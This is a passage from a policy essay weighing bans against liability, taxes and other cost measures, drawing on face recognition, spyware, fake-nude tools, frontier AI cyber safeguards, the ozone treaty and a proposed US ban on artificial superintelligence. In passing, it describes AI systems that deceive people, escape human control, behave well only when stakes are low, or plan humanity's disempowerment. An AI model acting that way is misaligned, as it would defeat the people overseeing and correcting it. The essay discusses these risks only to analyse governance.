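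Suppose a general-purpose model earns its developer $300 million a year, and people who misuse it to do dangerous biology cause $50 million of harm. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it still earns $250 million and keeps selling. It may raise its price to recover some of the cost, and a cancer researcher would then pay the same increase as a would-be poisoner. Only a charge of more than $300 million would make the developer quit, and the researcher would then lose the model too.

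The result changes if the developer can block the dangerous requests. Suppose a filter costs $15 million a year and prevents 90 percent of the harm, reducing damages from $50 million to $5 million. The developer gains from the filter if blocking harmless requests costs it less than $30 million in profit. If it loses $10 million, the filter saves it $20 million overall, but if it loses $40 million, paying for the harm is cheaper, so it leaves the dangerous ability in place. Liability can remove one ability from a general-purpose model if the filter is accurate enough.

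### Restricting one kind of use

While developers control access to a model, they can restrict its risky capabilities and still offer its useful ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but a weaker model answered when users asked about certain risky topics, including some in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went only to a small group that defends important computer systems. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, Fable performed about as well as Mythos where the safeguards were not triggered, and like the weaker model where they were.

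The safeguards sometimes blocked harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but probably affected many of the biologists and security specialists who had the most use for the model. An August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by roughly 85 percent, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. If lost profit in the example above fell by the same proportion, it would drop from $40 million to $6 million, and the developer would then choose the filter.

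Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next versions, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The two share an underlying model and cost the same, but organizations must apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research, so the safeguards reduced performance very little on that test. It lists only the Mythos scores for the two cybersecurity tests, so it is unclear how much hacking ability Fable retains.

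This evidence comes from the company that sells the models, and it shows more clearly what a developer can do than what would make one do it. The best evidence on outside pressure comes from June. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government issued an export control order over the models, and Anthropic disabled both for all users, including the version with safeguards. Two weeks later, officials let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that access to both models resumed worldwide after Anthropic added a new filter to block attempts at building exploits. The limit on market access first removed the useful abilities along with the dangerous one, then helped produce a more precise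 restriction.

Filters cannot handle every case, because the same skill may serve both attack and defense. Mythos Preview helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and an attacker could have used that ability to break in. A developer can distinguish hacking from unrelated uses such as poetry, but it has to know its customers to tell defenders from attackers, so Anthropic checks who is applying. By default, it also keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

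All of these restrictions control how users access the model. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it without the restrictions, so users no longer need a seller and there is no longer a means of separating one ability from the rest.

### Four capabilities compared

Face search, spyware, fake-nude tools and frontier cyber ability, meaning the hacking skill of the most advanced AI models, differ on both conditions.

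| Capability | Suppliers | Cost of entry | Separable from useful products? | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | A few known specialists | Moderate: good software and a large collection of photos | Yes, as a product, but police and stalkers can use the same search | Police and other agencies, shops, some individuals |
| Spyware | Specialist vendors, often behind resellers | High and recurring, because phone makers keep repairing flaws | Yes, but tracking a terrorist and tracking a journalist take the same tool | Governments |
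| Fake-nude tools | Many small sites, often anonymous | Low, because operators can adapt published models | Yes, if a general image tool has filters; a dedicated site has nothing else to sell | Consumers |
| Frontier cyber ability | A few closed developers, then anyone with an open model | Very high for training, low for users after publication | From other abilities, while the model is closed; hardly at all from defense | Businesses, security teams, governments, criminals |

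For face search, damages for each person scanned work well against private suppliers because they can be identified, have assets and face many potential plaintiffs. Police buyers need other measures, such as purchasing conditions or liability for the force itself. Websites could also make it more expensive for new suppliers to enter the market by making users' photos harder to copy in bulk.

Spyware vendors need investors and a steady supply of security flaws, so financial sanctions and better phone security can both hurt them, but governments that want spyware can protect favored vendors. Cheap AI hacking may also make it less expensive to enter the market. The Firefox attacks are not yet evidence of this, because they worked only on flaws that the browser's maker had already found, and spyware vendors rely heavily on unknown ones. If open models become good at finding unknown flaws, smaller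 vendors could enter the market, although phone makers could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

Makers of fake-nude tools are the most vulnerable to losing payment, login and hosting services. If the 85 sites in Indicator's survey earned a combined $36 million a year, the average was about $420,000, so even a modest loss of customers could make a site not worth running. A $15 million compliance cost would be about 35 times the average site's income, but an anonymous operator would ignore it. Compliance costs and liability make more sense for large image generators and chatbots. Neither affects someone who already has a suitable model on their own computer.

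The same $15 million would matter little to a company that sells frontier models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales had passed a yearly rate of $65 billion by August 2026, so it would earn that sum in about two hours. Only very large liability or the loss of a major market is likely to change such a company's behavior, and even then it would probably restrict access to the capability rather than give it up. Once an open model reaches the same level, officials can still put conditions on its hosts, but much of the work falls to defenders. At the current pace, they would have had about four to seven months by then to find and fix the flaws.

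## What a ban does that higher costs cannot, and the reverse

Weitzman's result, that steeply rising harm favors a fixed limit over a price, covers only part of the choice between a ban and a cost measure. Supporters of bans also make moral and practical arguments, and there are serious replies to each.

### Four arguments for prohibition

**Some harms are too large for a company to pay for.** A court can make a company pay only what it owns or can insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses a figure of about $20 billion for the damages that insurers could feasibly cover for a leading AI company. A catastrophe that did $5 trillion of harm would be 250 times as large, so nearly all of the loss would fall on other people.

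Opponents of a ban, such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, answer that such catastrophes are guesses, while the benefits lost to a ban are certain. But in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), ITIF accepts caution for nuclear power because a mistake could be catastrophic. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether a possible catastrophe justifies caution than about whether advanced AI is more like nuclear power or ordinary software.

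*Bring on the Technology Bans* (Toyama, 2019) gives a reason to treat software more strictly than reactors. Digital tools are easy to share, and governments have already used stolen American hacking techniques in attacks around the world. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, take so many resources to build that a treaty has kept them to eight or nine countries.

Tan thinks a charge can still help because the same flaw in a system could cause a small disaster or an unsurvivable one, and a developer cannot know beforehand which it would be. Having to pay for small disasters would then give the developer a reason to prevent both. The argument fails if a system can behave well when the stakes are low and badly only when they are high.

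Rich companies can afford very large charges. A charge of $1 billion a year would equal less than six days of Anthropic's sales. Toyama adds that large companies can pay for lobbying indefinitely and wait for the public to lose interest.

Officials could set a higher charge, and a ban enforced only by fines is also a price for a company that can afford them. Prison is different, because a company can pay a manager's fine but cannot go to prison in the manager's place. States are harder to deter with either charges or bans. The US never joined the treaty against cluster munitions, and its army still ordered the shells from an Israeli state company.

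A ban stigmatizes a technology, so people may avoid it even where nobody enforces the rule. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog gives an extreme example from England, where inventors and investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. European investors also shunned Textron over cluster munitions that were legal in the United States.

Public disapproval can come before any law, as it did when protests led IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to withdraw from police face recognition in 2020. A later ban may then reflect existing stigma rather than create it. The clearest separate effect of a ban is that banks and hosting firms find it easier to refuse customers whose business is illegal.

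A ban is easy to explain and police when officials can clearly define what it forbids, because a single sale is then enough to prove the offense. European lawmakers could ban dedicated fake-nude tools outright, but for general image generators they had to ask whether a company's safeguards were reasonable, which takes as much judgment as any safety rule.

### What happened after cities banned police face searches

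In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed within about two months, and Boston, Minneapolis and other cities did so later.

From the start, the San Francisco rule exempted the airport and the port, and it still let businesses and residents use the technology and officers use footage from private cameras, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The police had tested face recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it at the time, so the ban only prevented future use.

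Some officers then asked other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post found in police documents that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times after the ban, without getting a match. A regional intelligence center ran some of the searches and police in neighboring Daly City ran others, according to Biometric Update. Police in Austin, Texas, made at least 13 such requests from 2020 onward, and several led to arrests.

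Neither department appears to have authorized the searches. San Francisco's police said they had faced no consequences from the city, FindBiometrics reported. In both cities the ban therefore worked more like a higher cost, because an officer who wanted a search had to ask a favor, wait for the answer and risk discovery.

Other police forces thought their bans allowed some of this. The Markup (2021) asked several what they could still do:

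| City | What its police said they could still use |
|---|---|
| Madison, Wisconsin | Face searches run by businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Face searches run by other police forces, but not by businesses |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | Face searches run by either |

Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the Northampton ban contained no such exceptions. A city can close the gap by forbidding officers not only to run the software but also to request or use a result, but it would still need to find out when officers broke the rule.

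Documented requests came to about one a year in San Francisco and three a year in Austin. That is very few for large cities, which suggests that the bans did restrain the police. The true number could be higher, because the count includes only requests that officers wrote down. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

Several governments later loosened their bans. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's permission, then allowed it under conditions a year later. Vermont kept its ban but made an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, and in July 2022, as violent crime rose, its council let police use it to search for suspects in serious cases. For about two years, officers there received live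 alerts from a private network of cameras, which appears to have broken even the looser rules.

No published study appears to compare crime or wrongful arrests before and after a ban, so the nearest evidence comes from cities that adopted face recognition. The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues reported in 2022 that police forces using it had wider racial gaps in arrests. A 2024 study of 268 cities, also led by Johnson, linked it to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and found no wider racial gap in arrests for violent crime. Cities choose whether to adopt the technology, and those that do may differ in other ways, so neither study shows what effect a ban would have. The 2024 study does suggest that a ban could mean giving up a reduction in serious violence, which its supporters have to weigh against wrongful arrests and the tracking of innocent people.

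### The European Union's list of banned practices

The EU wrote bans into the same law that sets conditions for high-risk AI. Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has forbidden eight practices, to which lawmakers later added fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The original eight are:

- manipulating people by hidden or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm;
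- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect;
- scoring people on their social behavior and treating them badly for unrelated reasons;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
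- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing an attack.

Many of these bans are narrower than they sound. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call center may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not cover using it on customers. It also does not cover a program that judges an employee's mood from the text of an email, because text is not biometric data. A supplier can therefore keep the technology and sell it to different buyers or change the input.

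Authorities have been able to fine companies for these practices since August 2025, but none appears to have announced a fine for any of the eight. That could mean that companies have complied, or that authorities were not ready to look for violations. Jahangir (2026) noted in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that doubts were still growing in October 2026 about whether regulators had the resources to enforce the Act.

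Regulators have used privacy law to punish some of the same conduct. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank about €700,000 for using AI to analyze the emotions in customers' recorded calls. Clearview's unpaid fines also came under privacy law, and the new ban on building face databases gives European officials no more power to collect money in the United States. The ban mainly helps them with companies and customers inside the EU, who can no longer argue that such a database would be lawful with the right paperwork.

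### Four arguments for raising costs instead

Higher costs can preserve good uses that a ban would stop. ITIF objected that banning government use of face recognition would also stop investigators from using it against sex traffickers and people with false passports. A charge lets such uses continue if someone will pay for them.

However, willingness to pay is a poor guide to value, since a stalker may pay more than a charity searching for a missing child. High costs also removed thousands of harmless apps in Europe and new medical implants in the United States. Officials can exempt particular uses from the added costs, but they can write the same exemptions into a ban, as the EU did for emotion recognition in medicine. Raising costs has the clearest advantage over a ban when nobody can list the good uses in advance.

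Measures that raise costs need less political agreement than a ban. A city attorney can sue under old laws, and an agency can list a company without a vote. People who disagree about a risk can still agree that whoever causes the harm should pay for it. LawAI, an institute that studies the law of AI, argues that liability needs less political consensus than detailed rules do. In another essay, it argues that liability is indispensable because experts disagree so deeply about AI's dangers.

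The argument is weaker when existing law has gaps. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it, and in October 2026 some lawmakers were still calling for a replacement. Filling such a gap also takes a vote, though perhaps one that is easier to win than a vote on a ban.

Liability also deters developers least when they underestimate the risk. Suppose two developers are considering the same release, which could do $10 billion of harm. One puts the chance at 10 percent and expects to pay $1 billion. The other puts it at 1 percent and expects to pay $100 million. If the release would earn $500 million, only the more optimistic developer goes ahead, and that developer may be wrong. A ban would apply to both, whatever they believed about the risk.

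**Liability adjusts as knowledge grows.** Damages rise or fall with the harm that actually happens, so lawmakers do not have to predict it. A legislature that bans a technology too early may take years to notice its mistake. But lawsuits adjust only after someone has been hurt, and an injured person may wait years for a verdict. Bans can also move quickly. The EU's ban on fake-nude tools took effect less than a year after the Grok scandal, while the high-risk duties in the same law were still on hold.

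Measures that raise costs make suppliers reveal information. WhatsApp's lawsuit exposed NSO's prices and bank balance, whereas an illegal seller avoids keeping records. But a ban can also require reporting, as the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals does.

### Ozone: a tax and a ban together

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production in steps, and they later agreed to end it. Rich countries had to stop by January 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes.

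The United States added a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals that took effect in 1990, partly to stop the limits on them from enriching producers. Suppose a chemical costs 60 cents a pound to make and a cap makes it so scarce that customers pay $2. The producer gains $1.40 a pound from the scarcity, and a tax can take most of that. The rate depended on how much damage each chemical did, so CFC-113, which did 80 percent as much harm per pound as CFC-12, was taxed at 80 percent of the rate. The tax also covered imports, including products made with the chemicals, which limited the shift of production to countries without the tax.

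| Year | Tax on a pound of CFC-12 | American CFC production that the law allowed, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 | 100% |
| 1993 | $3.35 | 75% |
| 1995 | $5.35 | 25% |
| 1996 | $5.80 | None, apart from exempt uses |

American production, weighted by the damage each chemical did, fell from roughly 300,000 metric tons in 1986 to about 200,000 in 1990. The law still allowed the 1986 amount in 1990, so the cap alone cannot have forced the fall. The economist Robert Stavins has suggested that the tax may have become what held production down. But producers also knew a phase-out was coming, and DuPont, the largest, had promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the tax from that of expecting a ban.

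Worldwide, consumption fell from about 1.1 million tons in 1986 to about 35,000 in 2006, a drop of 97 percent. As with matches, the producers had something else to sell. The ban also relied on raising costs, because the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

People could evade both the ban and the tax on CFCs. Once new CFCs were illegal, smugglers brought them into the United States for owners of older cars, whose air conditioners still needed them. The tax had already made smuggling profitable, since a smuggler in 1995 avoided $5.35 in tax on every pound.

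The zero limit on CFC production made a later violation easy to recognize. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Under a tax alone, the scientists could have measured the same gas without knowing whether anyone had broken a law. But detection depended on the gas being measurable in the air everywhere, and a banned computer program leaves no such trace.

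### How each one ends

A legislature normally has to vote in public to repeal a ban it passed, whereas officials, a judge or a customer can end a cost measure with much less notice.

| Measure | What ended or weakened it | Who decided | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans' ban on police face recognition | A looser ordinance | City council | 19 months |
| Lithuania's ban on cluster munitions | Withdrawal from the treaty | Government and parliament | About 14 years |
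| US sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa | Removal from the list | Treasury | Less than two years |
| WhatsApp's $167.7 million award against NSO | Reduction to $4.4 million | One judge | Five months |
| The end of American cluster munition orders | A contract with an Israeli state company | US Army | Almost nine years |
| US export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Permission for over 100 organizations to use Mythos | US officials | Two weeks |

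Voters and campaigners can organize before a repeal. Lithuania's withdrawal took effect months after its government announced the decision, which gave other treaty members time to object. Nobody had that chance before the Treasury removed the Intellexa names from its sanctions list. A company under sanctions can hope that a friendly official will lift them, as NSO's owners seem to, while a company facing a statute needs a majority to repeal it.

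The difference comes mostly from who can change the rule. The ozone tax is set by statute and still rises 45 cents a pound every year, three decades after the phase-out. A president can cancel an executive-order ban in a day. Bans can also weaken without repeal, as San Francisco's did each time an officer asked another police force for help and nobody punished it.

Being able to reverse a restriction quickly is sometimes an advantage. The two-week order against Anthropic's models would have harmed their users much more if it had been a statute, and officials had a reason to lift it once the company had a new filter. A permanent ban is most useful when new evidence is unlikely to change the case for it, as with tools that serve no good purpose.

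### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which by most accounts does not exist yet. The bill aims to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

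The bill combines several of the tools compared here:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a ban on systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or greatly speed up AI research;
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- after the pause, a duty to submit plans before development and get approval before release, which is a compliance cost.

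A person who breaks the bans could face 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties address the concern that a rich company would simply pay.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that a number of employees at AI companies support the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, expects an existential catastrophe on the current path. Cappelletti wrote that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

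The bill's weakest point is its definition of what it bans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one precursor trait. The sponsors' press release said current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are listed traits. By that account, the bill would outlaw products that millions of people use, including copies of open-weight models on home computers. Criminal penalties would also apply to people who acted recklessly without intending to break the law.

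Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised AI's potential in medicine, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The narrower aim may attract Republican votes, but Reason notes that the original bill uses the term once without defining it. It is also hard to distinguish a researcher using an AI assistant from an AI system doing the research.

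Companies may already be approaching that line. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to using AI in research and development.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects that only another act of Congress could undo the permanent ban, and that measuring a system against human ability is harder than the sponsors assume. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more capable systems once they showed an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. That would still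 be a ban, but developers could end it by solving the control problem, so it would reward safety research. The sponsors might answer that a company under commercial pressure will persuade the authority too early. Whether that would happen depends on whether anyone can recognize a safe system, which is also the weak point of Tan's deposit.

ITIF (2026) argues that China would continue even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give away the lead without removing the danger. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar dismissed relying on companies' voluntary promises, saying no other industry does this. The ozone treaty is an encouraging precedent, since it also began without every country. But CFC producers had substitutes, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air.

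Maas's history of abandoned technologies partly supports both sides. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered, even though many people had thought the spread of such weapons inevitable. But restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, earned nothing along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI has several developers in at least two rival countries, and they sell a profitable product at every stage.

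### Liability or resilience instead

Some people who reject a ban would rely on the courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) conceded that liability is a poor way to provide public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay, such as safety research that every developer could use. The larger problem with superintelligence is that courts can't award damages after a disaster that destroys them.

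Other supporters of liability use it as an argument against any new rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, criticized the investor Joe Lonsdale for this, along with David Sacks, who had shared Lonsdale's remarks. Marcus wants companies to pay for the damage they cause, but sees no reason for that to rule out regulation. The investor Mark Cuban replied to Sacks that someone still has to pass new liability laws for AI or work out how the current ones apply.

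Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have a different forecast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. To test the claim that AI can take over AI research, they had frontier AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced fastest, and open-ended work. That is compatible with METR's estimate, which concerned well-specified tasks. Newer models may do better.

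They advise making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. They think slowing the technology can buy valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on restricting access to them. Bans and cost measures both act on suppliers, but a hospital that installs security updates promptly and keeps working backups is better protected whether an attacker uses a commercial model, a stolen account or a free download. Britain's experience in late 2026 supports this for hacking, since ordinary good practice could have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks that officials had seen.

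Resilience works best against harms that come as many small incidents, because defenders learn from the early ones. Backups and updates would do little against a system that could defeat every defender on its first attempt. How much to rely on resilience instead of a ban therefore depends on how likely such a system is. Kapoor and colleagues think one is much less likely than the bill's supporters do.
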